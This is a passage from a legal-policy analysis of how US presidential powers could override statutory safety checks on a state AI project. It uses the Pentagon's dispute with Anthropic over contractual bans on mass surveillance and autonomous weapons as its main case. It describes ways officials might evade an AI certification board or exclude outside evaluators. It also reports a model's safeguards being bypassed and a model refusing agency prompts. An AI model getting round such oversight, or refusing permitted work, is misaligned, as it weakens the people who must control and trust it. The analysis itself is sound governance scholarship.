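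The revocation did not change the DPA's information power. Congress let presidents collect such information but never required them to, so a president could ask for the same reports again at any time. A safety rule that rests on such a permission would probably be weaker still inside a state AI project. Companies at least know when they no longer owe a report, whereas officials in a government laboratory can stop writing one without telling anyone outside.

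### The dispute over Anthropic's contract

US intelligence and defense agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. The usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one and allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. But it always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a person in control. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not technically enforce them or see how the Pentagon used the model.

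The Pentagon did not treat the limits as a danger at first. It gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, during talks about a new deployment, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language.

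Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave mainly practical reasons for refusing. He did not think Claude was reliable enough to run lethal weapons on its own, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address, so a use could be lawful only because Congress had never considered it. The company also objected on moral grounds, saying that dropping the limits would contradict its founding purpose. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered several times to help it move to another supplier.

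Hegseth argued that a supplier should not have a veto over military operations, which are already subject to law. His under secretary, Emil Michael, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either limit. Michael also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, although Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection to it. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief on the Pentagon's side, made a more moderate argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but not that a mission-critical supplier may reserve control over lawful military uses.

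Even critics of what the Pentagon did next took this concern seriously. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, called it "a real argument about reliability", since a vendor that can restrict uses during an operation creates a single point of failure. They also cited Anthropic's statement that the two limits had not affected a single mission. Even if the limits had caused no trouble so far, a commander might not want to risk them causing trouble during a war.

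On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work. Alternatively, he said, he might invoke the DPA to compel the company to supply its services without the restrictions.

### The same model without the contract limits

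Whether the DPA allows this depends on what the government orders. Rozenshtein distinguished two possible demands. The Pentagon could order Anthropic to supply the existing Claude without the contractual limits, or to retrain Claude to remove certain safety restrictions from the model itself. He then asked whether the DPA can force a company to make a product it doesn't already make, and whether each demand would require Anthropic to do so.

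Hegseth's threat is most naturally read as being about the contract. The Title I power to put government orders ahead of others would not have helped him, because the Pentagon already had access to Claude. He would have needed the powers to make a company accept a contract and to allocate services "upon such conditions" as the president thinks necessary. The government would argue that Claude without the two clauses has the same weights and capabilities, so it was asking for an existing product on different terms. Anthropic would answer that the restrictions are part of the service it sells, and that it offers unrestricted Claude to nobody.

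Facts that emerged later in court favour the government on this point. If Anthropic could not enforce the limits technically, deleting them from the contract would not have changed the software. Anthropic had also already written a different policy for defense customers, which makes its terms look separable from the model. But the two disputed limits were in every version of the terms the Pentagon received, so the company could truthfully say that it had never sold Claude without them.

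The Commerce Department's regulations on rated orders let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale or payment", or if the order is for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform. Anthropic could have tried both grounds. But Commerce can direct otherwise, so they protect a company much less against a cabinet determined to enforce an order than against a contracting officer who overreaches.

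Anthropic could also have invoked the major questions doctrine, under which courts require clear authorization from Congress before they read a power of vast importance into a statute. The Supreme Court had used it days earlier against Trump's emergency tariffs. But Congress wrote the DPA to direct the economy, and changing the terms on which one company sells one product is not obviously a vast use of it. The stakes would look larger to a court that considered what the limits prevented, such as mass surveillance of Americans.

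The First Amendment would probably have helped the company least here. An order to supply a service without two conditions regulates what the company sells, and leaves Amodei free to keep criticising autonomous weapons. Overall, Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation power arguably favoured the government in this version of the dispute. He also quoted Charlie Bullock, who has written on how the DPA applies to AI, as saying neither side's argument was "a slam dunk".

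### A retrained model

A retrained Claude looks much more like a new product, but the government could still rely on the DPA's broad definition of services. Some agencies, including the Federal Emergency Management Agency, have long held that they can force companies to accept contracts for things the companies don't ordinarily make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, replied that if Congress meant this, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law." The Office of Legal Counsel agreed with the agencies in its Sable opinion, which came out a week after Rozenshtein's analysis, but the opinion does not bind courts.

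On the refusal rules, Anthropic could argue that removing safety training is a service it has never performed for any customer. The government's best answer would be that Anthropic already makes dedicated models for national security users, called Claude Gov, so the order is for the same work to a different specification. A court might well reject this, because tailoring a model for a customer is different from removing features the company considers essential. But the line between an existing and a new product is less clear for AI models, which developers constantly retrain, than for steel.

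The major questions doctrine is also a stronger objection to this demand. Under the government's reading, a general power to "allocate" services would let a president decide how a private company's most important product behaves. Rozenshtein compared the demand with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of those requests because the government was asking for authority "that Congress chose not to confer". The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, which fills gaps in court procedure and gives no power of its own to compel production. The DPA does give that power, so the government would start from a better position than the FBI did. The Apple case mainly suggests that judges are uncomfortable ordering a company to build something at odds with its product.

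Ordering a company to retrain its model also raises a serious First Amendment question. If training decisions resemble an editor's choices, an order to remove a model's objections to mass surveillance would force the company to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, but several justices questioned how far this principle extends. No court has decided whether it covers training a language model.

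Anthropic's account of its training would help with this argument. Amodei has written that training on principles and values gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality", which sounds more like authorship than manufacturing. But the same words can support the Pentagon, because Anthropic's claim to shape a model's values deliberately implies that it could shape them in ways its military customers don't want. The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit quoted Amodei's words in its later ruling on the dispute, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), while explaining how Anthropic builds restrictions into its models.

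The two demands may be hard to separate in practice. Deleting the contract limits would give the Pentagon permission to use Claude for surveillance, but the model might still refuse some of the work. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The government could therefore win the easier case on contract terms and still need to win the harder one on retraining. Even then, it would need the company's researchers to do the work, and Title I could not stop them from resigning.

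Rozenshtein expected that a company facing a formal DPA order would comply under protest, because refusal is a crime, and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order. He also thought Hegseth's threat only had to be credible enough to change the company's behaviour, even if Hegseth would not win. Other leading developers had reportedly already agreed to the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work. Legal uncertainty helps the government because a company can't easily tell its investors that refusing is safe when its own lawyers cannot say whether the order would be valid.

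### From compulsion to exclusion

Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February, and the administration responded with measures other than the DPA. The next day, more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline, Trump posted an instruction to every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then posted a directive to the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any business with the company, including business unrelated to defense.

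The change of approach was hard to explain, because a DPA order would have implied that national defense needed Claude, whereas the designation implied that Claude threatened it. Endrias and Rozenshtein emphasized this contradiction and noted that the Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for another six months. They also cited a Wall Street Journal report that US strikes on Iran had used Anthropic's technology hours after Trump announced the ban. The day after the designation, OpenAI announced a classified contract with the Pentagon and said that it too ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. If those limits depend on existing law and Pentagon policy, as some readers of the published language suspected, the government can loosen them by changing its policy.

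Under the DPA, Anthropic would have been fighting an order to work for the government. After the switch to another statute, it was instead fighting exclusion, which it estimated could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. A president who cannot clearly compel a supplier to abandon a safety limit may find it easier to punish the supplier for keeping it, and other companies will notice the example.

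Two procurement laws let the government exclude a supplier in this way, and the Pentagon used both. Disputes under the two laws go to different courts, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. The courts reached opposite results.

| | California case | Washington case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Court | Federal district court, Judge Rita Lin | D.C. Circuit, three judges |
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
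| Whose interference counts as a risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| First ruling | Injunction for Anthropic, 26 March | Request to suspend the designation refused, 8 April |
| Decision | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon by two to one, 25 September |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because the company refused a contract term |

The case before Lin also covered Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She held that the administration had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech and denied it a fair hearing, and that the designation broke the statute. The government had first suggested that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. By the time of the judgment, it no longer disputed that the company has no access to a deployed model, which stays fixed until someone replaces it. Lin also noted that Michael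 had emailed Amodei on 4 March, after the formal designation, to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In her view, Hegseth's DPA threat was evidence against the government, because a company essential to national security is unlikely to be a saboteur.

The D.C. Circuit accepted a different version of the risk. Its majority was more concerned with how Anthropic might design Claude than with a remote off switch. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" the company might build the model to refuse tasks that the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). The statute before him made this risk easier to accept because it covers manipulation by "any person". The statute before Lin covers only "an adversary", a term that does not easily describe an American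 company in a contract dispute.

The Washington statute also has an urgency clause. An agency head must normally give a supplier notice and a chance to respond before excluding it, but may delay both when "an urgent national security interest" requires immediate action. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic first and heard its response afterwards, and the majority found that this satisfied due process. On free speech, the majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a term the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the argument in May, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao had questioned whether judges could second-guess Hegseth on such a risk at all, and that Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black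 box".

The difference in wording between the two statutes explains part of the split, but not the disagreement about motive. Lin had stronger evidence of motive for the broadest measures, because Trump and Hegseth announced them in posts attacking the company's politics. A ban on all commercial dealings with military contractors went far beyond removing a risky product from Pentagon systems. The appeals court was reviewing a narrower action, the Pentagon's decision about its own supply chain, where the government's interest in choosing a reliable supplier is strongest. Even Lin accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose another AI vendor.

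After the September ruling, the Pentagon could keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defense work, despite the judgment in California. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argued that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The full court had not answered by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably take the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive.

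The early rulings may be a better guide than the final ones to how a dispute over a safety condition would go in a crisis. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed a financial loss to one company against "judicial management" of how the Pentagon obtains vital AI technology during an active conflict. The Pentagon's exclusion under the Washington statute then stayed in place for more than five months before the court decided whether it was lawful. A board trying to stop the deployment of an uncertified model could cite a more serious harm than lost revenue, but it would still be asking judges to interfere with the military's use of AI, possibly during a war.

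### What changes if Congress writes the limit

If Congress had banned the use of AI for mass surveillance of Americans before the dispute, the Pentagon could have kept its "any lawful use" clause without that clause permitting such surveillance. Anthropic, which feared that use, would have had less reason to insist on its own wording. Rozenshtein similarly thinks that if Congress had set rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons, the company would have been far more comfortable selling to the military and the DPA threat would never have arisen.

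The Pentagon would also have lost its most appealing argument, Hegseth's complaint that "unelected tech executives" were trying to control military operations, because members of Congress are elected. He would have had to argue instead that the president's command of the armed forces overrides a statute, which is much harder than arguing that a supplier should not have a veto.

A contract limit binds the government only while it uses that supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers to choose from, and OpenAI signed within a day of the designation. A statute that governs the whole state AI project would apply whichever supplier the project used. It would also make Rozenshtein's distinction between existing and new products much less important, because its ban would cover both the existing Claude and a retrained one.

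A similar distinction arises under condition A. If the board certifies a model and the developer then retrains it to remove safety restrictions, it is fairly clearly a different model and needs a new certificate. If the government only deletes limits from the contract, the model has not changed, and officials will say that the certificate still holds. But the board may have approved the model on the assumption that nobody would use it to select targets. Whether the certificate covers the new use would then depend on whether Congress required the board to certify models alone or models together with their permitted uses.

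Supply chain powers could also undermine condition B. Evaluators often bring their own testing software, so an agency head might call an evaluator a risk to the project's systems and exclude it as a supplier. Foreign evaluators would be the easiest to exclude, since Congress wrote these laws with foreign suppliers in mind. A statute that guarantees outside access would give evaluators a good argument against exclusion, but under the urgency clause they might lose access before they could make it.

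A statute has one practical disadvantage compared with Anthropic's contract, which is that a state AI project may have no outside party willing and able to defend the limits. Anthropic knew about the limits in its contract, cared about them and could afford to defend them. It had cases in two courts five days after the Pentagon's letter arrived, and it could also refuse to sign. In a state project, the question of what counts as lawful use will first go to the executive's own lawyers.

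## National emergency declarations and IEEPA

Congress lets a president use the Defense Production Act at any time, but it makes many other powers available only after an emergency declaration. In many countries, the constitution lets a head of state suspend rights during an emergency. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, points out that American law differs on paper, because the president's emergency powers come mainly from Congress.

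If a president declared a national emergency because a rival country seemed about to overtake the state AI project, the declaration would not by itself suspend any law. It would let the president use a set of standby powers, but the president's lawyers would have to find one whose wording covers condition A, B or C, and very few come close to doing so.

### How an emergency starts, continues and ends

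The National Emergencies Act (NEA) grew out of a Senate committee set up in 1973 to deal with emergencies that earlier presidents had never ended, a history that LegBranch's *The National Emergencies Act of 1976* recounts. Congress switched off the powers that rested on those old declarations and laid down a procedure for new ones:

1. The president declares an emergency, sends the proclamation to Congress immediately and publishes it in the Federal Register. The Act does not define an emergency or ask for evidence of one.
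2. The president names the provisions of law that officials will use, either in the declaration or in a later published order. Without this step the declaration has no legal effect, according to Harvard Law School's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026).
3. Every six months, each house of Congress must meet to consider a vote on ending the emergency.
4. The emergency ends on its anniversary unless the president publishes a renewal notice in the preceding 90 days and sends it to Congress.
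5. The president can end the emergency at any time by proclamation, and Congress can end it by a joint resolution that becomes law.

The duty to publish emergency declarations is the most useful part of these rules for protecting a safety condition. A president cannot use standby powers under a secret declaration, so overriding a condition this way creates a public record, which simply ignoring the condition would not. The record may reveal little, since an order can cite a section number without mentioning the AI project.

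Only the president can declare a national emergency under the Act. On 2 December 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders declared on the Senate floor that AI was a national emergency, but the speech changed no law, as Gioino (2026) explains in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*. Sanders wanted Congress to pause advanced AI, but a president could just as easily use a declaration to speed up its development.

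A national emergency can continue in practice even if the White House misses the deadline to renew it. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* notes that one of the emergencies over Iran technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the White House published its renewal notice late. Trump renewed it as though it had never lapsed. A safety board that relied on an emergency expiring would need someone willing to challenge a late renewal in court.

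Ending an emergency also does little to undo what officials have already done. Officials must stop using the emergency powers, but the NEA preserves "any action taken or proceeding pending not finally concluded" when the emergency ends. The U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives* reprints this clause. If officials had used an emergency power to sign a contract or start constructing a building, Congress could not cancel either just by ending the emergency.

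### Why Congress needs two-thirds

Congress originally gave itself a much stronger check. Under the 1976 Act, the two houses could end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which takes a simple majority in each and does not go to the president. Congress had put similar "legislative vetoes" in many statutes, including an immigration law that let either house reverse a decision not to deport someone. The House used that law against Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed a student visa. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president to sign or veto.

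In 1985 Congress amended the National Emergencies Act (NEA) so that it would end emergencies by joint resolution, which the president can veto, instead of by concurrent resolution. A president who has just declared an emergency will usually want to keep it, so Congress now normally needs a two-thirds vote in both houses to end one.

In 2019 Congress voted twice to end a national emergency but could not override President Trump's vetoes. On 15 February Trump signed a spending bill that left out most of the money he wanted for a wall on the Mexican border, and on the same day he declared an emergency there to get the money another way. The House voted by 245 to 182 to end the emergency, with 13 Republicans in favour, and the Senate agreed by 59 to 41. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House's override vote of 248 to 181 fell 38 votes short of two-thirds. Congress passed a second resolution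 that autumn, which Trump also vetoed, and the Senate's override vote of 53 to 36 fell seven short.

A joint resolution can end an emergency if the president signs it, as Joe Biden did when Congress ended the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023. But a president who needs an emergency to deploy an uncertified model is unlikely to sign one. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, but they would still need many Republican votes to end an emergency that Trump wants to keep.

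The six-month reviews have put little pressure on presidents. In the Act's first four decades, Congress voted only once to end an emergency, the one over the border wall, according to an early edition of the Brennan Center's guide to emergency powers. The NEA includes a fast track, under which a committee has 15 calendar days to report a resolution and the full house must vote within three more days. But a majority in either house can change this timetable, because the Act treats it as an ordinary rule of that house. The House of Representatives has done so for several emergencies since 2019. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* adds that the Act does not specify how to calculate the deadlines, and that its text seems to allow unrelated amendments. Opponents of a resolution could use either to delay it.

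### What a declaration unlocks

The Brennan Center has listed 150 legal powers that can become available in a national emergency, according to Michigan Public (2025). A summary of the Brennan Center's *A Guide to Emergency Powers and their Use* (2018) divides them into 137 that the president can use alone and 13 that also need action by Congress. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) counts nearly 100 that require only the declaration.

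About 50 national emergencies were in force in June 2026, according to the Brennan Center's list. The oldest dates from November 1979, when Jimmy Carter froze Iranian government property during the hostage crisis. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* puts the total at 48 and notes that Congress never expected every president simply to renew the emergencies they inherited.

A president might not need to declare a new emergency for AI. Barack Obama declared an emergency over foreign hacking in 2015. Joe Biden later used it for part of his AI order, and Donald Trump renewed it in March 2026. Other existing emergencies cover foreign threats to the technology supply chain and American investment in sensitive technologies abroad. A president could begin an override by amending one of these old orders, which would attract less attention than declaring a new emergency.

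Courts rarely block an emergency declaration itself. Diamond explains that judges often treat the existence of an emergency as a "political question", one the Constitution leaves to the elected branches. They are much more willing to decide whether the president has exceeded the power the declaration activated. When that power has no conditions of its own, judges have little basis for finding that the president exceeded it.

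Diamond's main example is the energy emergency Trump declared on his first day back in office. Trump said the country produced too little energy, while his administration was trying to stop wind farms from being built. The declaration let him drop the usual limits on investments under the DPA, because the Act waives them in any national emergency.

Diamond thinks courts should look harder at a president's reasons when the record suggests bad faith. They have sometimes done so, as when a judge blocked Trump from taking control of National Guard troops in Oregon because his decision was "simply untethered to facts". But the law on calling up the Guard lists the situations in which a president may do it, so the judge could check the facts against that list. A judge asked whether a rival's AI progress counts as an emergency would have no such list, and most of the evidence would probably be classified.

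The board would do better to argue about which power the president had named. A declaration citing a standby power over the call-up of reserve officers, for example, would not affect condition A. The danger comes from the few powers that Congress wrote to apply despite other laws, two of which could matter to an AI project.

### Military construction and the border wall

When the president declares an emergency that requires "use of the armed forces", section 2808 of title 10 of the U.S. Code lets the Secretary of Defense undertake military construction that Congress has not authorised. The construction must be necessary to support that use, but the Secretary may undertake it "without regard to any other provision of law". The Pentagon must pay for it from construction funds it has not yet committed.

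Trump used this power for the border wall. In September 2019 the Pentagon took $3.6 billion from 127 planned construction projects and put it into barriers. Opponents sued, and in October 2020 the Ninth Circuit ruled against the government, two to one. It held that the wall was not necessary to support the troops at the border, who were there to help a civilian agency. It also held that the wall was not military construction. The government had assigned the borderland to Fort Bliss, an army base in Texas, but the court rejected the argument that this made the wall part of a base.

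The words "without regard to any other provision of law" did not make the project lawful, because they apply only to construction that the section covers. A president relying on similar words to override a safety condition would likewise first have to show that the statute covers the action.

The victory came too late to have much effect. The trial judge had ruled against the Pentagon in December 2019 but suspended his own order during the appeal, so officials could keep spending. In a separate case, the Fifth Circuit threw out a suit by El Paso County, Texas, because the county lacked standing. Biden ended the emergency in January 2021, and the Supreme Court never decided what section 2808 allows.

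A data centre would fit the section much better than the wall did. If the army put one on an existing base to run models for a military campaign, the government could plausibly call it military construction that supported the armed forces. The Secretary could then skip environmental reviews and competitive bidding. Money would be a bigger obstacle, because Congress's defense bill for 2021 capped spending under the section at $500 million for each emergency, or $100 million if all the construction is inside the United States. A frontier data centre costs billions, so the Pentagon could build only a small facility or part of a large one.

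Section 2808 frees the Secretary to undertake construction, but it would not let anyone deploy an uncertified model in the new building. Condition A would still apply because Congress attached it to deployment. If Congress had instead required the board's approval before anyone built a data centre for the project, section 2808 could override that requirement.

Condition C is more exposed in practice, since a new facility on a closed military base would be a good place to hide a training run from the certification board. The Pentagon must report its section 2808 projects to congressional committees, but that section does not require it to tell the board.

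### Changing defense contracts

Public Law 85-804 (1958) lets the president authorise defense agencies to make or change contracts "without regard to other provisions of law" on the making, performance or amendment of contracts, whenever he thinks this would help national defense. The president can use this power only during a national emergency and for six months afterwards, but presidents have kept dozens of emergencies going for years, so it is in effect always available. The NEA exempts the power from the usual procedure, so a president does not have to name it in a declaration.

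Agencies mostly use the law for routine purposes, such as paying more to a supplier that would otherwise go bankrupt or correcting a mistake in a contract. They also use it to indemnify contractors, or promise to cover their losses, against unusually hazardous risks. An agency could make that promise to an AI company worried about being sued if an uncertified model caused a disaster. This would remove one of the company's reasons for insisting on a certificate, though it would not make the deployment lawful.

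Suppose condition B, on evaluators, exists only as a clause in a contract between the government and the company that runs the project. A contracting officer ordinarily cannot give up one of the government's contractual rights without getting something in return, but under Public Law 85-804 the agency could delete the clause without asking for anything.

The company would have to agree, because the law frees the government from restrictions on its own contracting but does not force the other party to sign. The law would therefore not have helped Pete Hegseth against Anthropic. It is most useful to an agency whose contractor also wants to drop a safety condition.

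A condition in a statute is safer, though its wording matters. If Congress prohibits officials from deploying a model without a certificate, that is a rule about deployment, and Public Law 85-804 does not let an agency disregard it. If Congress instead requires every contract for the project to include a clause requiring certification, the government's lawyers will argue that this is a law about making contracts, which the agency may disregard, and they might well win. The two versions would ordinarily have the same effect, but only the deployment rule would clearly still apply in an emergency.

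### What IEEPA covers

Presidents have invoked the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 in most national emergencies, usually to impose sanctions. To use the act, the president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States.

After that he may investigate, regulate, compel, cancel or prohibit many kinds of dealings in property, including acquiring, using, transferring, importing and exporting it. He may also freeze these dealings during an investigation. The main limit is that a foreign country or one of its nationals must have some interest in the property. Deliberately breaking an IEEPA order can bring up to 20 years in prison, compared with one year under the DPA.

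Congress took four kinds of activity out of the president's reach, and each would protect a foreign evaluator only a little.

| Exception | What it protects | Use to a foreign evaluator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal communications | Calls, letters and messages that transfer nothing of value | Can discuss worries about a model with staff |
| Humanitarian donations | Food, clothing and medicine, unless the president makes certain findings | None |
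| Information materials | Publications, films, recordings and similar works in any format | Can probably send in a finished report |
| Travel | Fares, lodging and other ordinary travel costs | Can pay for a trip, but gains no right to enter the country or the laboratory |

In August 2020 Trump used IEEPA to restrict the Chinese-owned app TikTok, but a federal judge in Washington blocked the restrictions under the exception for information because they interfered with informational materials and personal communications. A safety evaluation fits the exception less easily. The Treasury Department, which administers most sanctions, has long held that the exception covers existing works but not commissioned ones. On that view, an evaluator could publish last year's findings but could not accept a contract to test this year's model.

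### The tariff ruling

In 2025 Trump used IEEPA to impose tariffs on nearly every country, citing emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits. The Supreme Court ruled against him six to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* on 20 February 2026. The decision is the best recent evidence of how judges read an emergency statute when a president claims a new power under it.

Six justices agreed that IEEPA does not authorize the president to impose tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for them that the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress, and that a tariff is a tax. The government relied on the words "regulate" and "importation", which are 16 words apart in IEEPA. None of the statute's nine verbs granting powers to the president refers to tariffs or duties, whereas Congress names them explicitly when it lets a president impose them. The government could not cite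 any statute in which the power to regulate included the power to tax. Its reading would also have made part of IEEPA unconstitutional, because the same verbs apply to exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax. No earlier president had used IEEPA for tariffs in the statute's nearly 50 years.

Only three justices, Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, also relied on the major questions doctrine. Roberts wrote that emergency statutes are not exempt from it, and he quoted Robert Jackson's warning about emergency powers in the steel case. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought ordinary interpretation was enough. Gorsuch replied that they had used the doctrine under another name. The three dissenters, Brett Kavanaugh, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, would not have applied it to tariffs.

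The board's lawyers could therefore cite a majority of the Court for reading an emergency statute closely, but not for the broader claim that a president always needs clear statutory language to act in a crisis. Even the majority's reasoning is of limited use to them, because much of it depended on the special status of taxation, and a certification rule is not a tax. The Court also expressly declined to define IEEPA's outer limits.

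The opinion might even help a president who relied on the DPA. Roberts distinguished an older case about oil imports partly because the statute in that case let the president take such action "as he deems necessary". He noted that IEEPA does not contain "such sweeping, discretion-conferring language". Title I of the DPA has similar language, so government lawyers could argue that the tariff ruling does not affect their reading of the DPA.

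The case moved faster than usual, but the decision still came more than a year after Trump's first tariff orders. The decision also left the emergency declarations in place. Trump ended the tariffs the day of the ruling and renewed the emergency over trade deficits a month later, so he kept every other power in IEEPA.

### Why conditions A and C survive IEEPA

IEEPA covers dealings with a foreign element, but condition A concerns an American board certifying an American project. If the president sincerely believed that a foreign rival's progress was an extraordinary threat, that would satisfy the requirement for an emergency. IEEPA would still apply only if the deployment involved property in which a foreigner had an interest.

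IEEPA applies to property in which a foreign national has "any interest". The president's lawyers might find such an interest in an AI company's shareholders, since several AI developers have taken money from investment funds in the Gulf. If a model counted as that kind of property, the power to "direct and compel" its use would look rather like a power to order its deployment. Company law is an obstacle to this argument, because shareholders own shares in a company, not its assets. A government-owned laboratory would have no foreign shareholders, so the argument would not apply to it.

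Even if a court accepted the foreign interest, nothing in IEEPA lets the president suspend another statute. It lacks section 2808's wording about "any other provision of law". Condition A would also be the later and more specific law, which counts in its favour for the same reasons as under the DPA.

An older case, *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), supports this. The president had suspended Americans' lawsuits against Iran to carry out the deal that freed the American hostages there, and the Supreme Court held that the terms of IEEPA did not authorise the suspension. If IEEPA does not let a president suspend a private lawsuit, it is hard to see how it could let him repeal an act of Congress. The Court still upheld the suspension, because Congress had accepted similar settlements for many years. The president could not rely on that reasoning to defeat condition A, because Congress would have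 forbidden what he wanted to do.

IEEPA would not override Condition C, for the same reasons. An order to continue a training run in Virginia has no obvious foreign element, and IEEPA gives the president no authority over the board. He could use it to block a foreign chip supplier or a foreign customer of the contractor, but neither step would stop the board from halting the run.

### How condition B could fail

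Foreign evaluators are the sort of people IEEPA covers. If a president found that a hostile state was trying to steal frontier models through evaluation groups abroad, he could declare an emergency, or reuse the existing one over hacking, and prohibit transactions that give certain foreign groups access to the project's models. The evaluators' contracts, fees and perhaps accounts on the project's computers would be property in which they had an interest.

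Trump has already used IEEPA against an outside body that investigates people the government wants to protect. In February 2025 he declared an emergency over the International Criminal Court, which had pursued cases involving American and Israeli personnel, and imposed sanctions on it. He renewed that emergency in January 2026. The sanctions also threatened Americans who worked with the court. In July 2025 a federal judge in Maine stopped the government, on free speech grounds, from enforcing them against two human rights advocates. American staff at a foreign evaluation group could make the same free speech argument about publishing their views, but it would be much weaker as an argument for access to a classified laboratory.

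The evaluators' best argument would be condition B itself. If Congress has specifically required access for foreign evaluators, an order that excludes all of them contradicts the statute, and the statute should prevail. An order against one group is easier to defend, because the president could say that the project still meets the condition as long as other foreign groups remain welcome. He could then object to the next group as well, and the courts would have to decide when a series of individual security decisions had become a refusal to obey the statute.

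Evaluators placed under sanctions would lose access while they contested the decision. The Treasury usually gives no warning before it imposes sanctions, since a warned target could move its money. A blocked group can sue or ask the department to reconsider, but either can take months. In the meantime, the contractor would have to choose between breaking a safety statute and risking prosecution under IEEPA, and most companies' lawyers would tell them to lock the evaluators out.

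A president may not need to declare an emergency to restrict who can use an AI model. In a letter on 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any "foreign person" anywhere, including its own foreign employees. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) reports that Amazon researchers had apparently found a way round the models' safeguards, and that Amazon's chief executive had told the Treasury Secretary. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

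The government relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a permanent law that requires no emergency declaration, yearly renewal or vote in Congress. Its use here is open to doubt because when a foreigner queries a model on an American server, the software never leaves the country and may not count as exported. One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded any authority Congress had given. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 a week later.

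A safety statute that guaranteed foreign evaluators access would give them a stronger case than that customer had, but a similar order might also cut off American evaluators. Although the order to Anthropic covered only foreign users, Anthropic concluded that it could obey only by turning the models off for everybody, and they stayed off for 18 days. A contractor running a state AI project might do the same with its evaluation system.

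## Wartime authority and the claim that Congress cannot bind the president

A war would give the president's lawyers more statutes to cite against a safety condition. It would also strengthen their bolder argument that no act of Congress can limit how the commander in chief fights. Politicians use "wartime authority" to mean both the powers in those statutes and the power claimed in that argument, whether Congress has declared the war, Congress has only authorised it, or the president has begun it alone.

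### Declared, authorised and presidential wars

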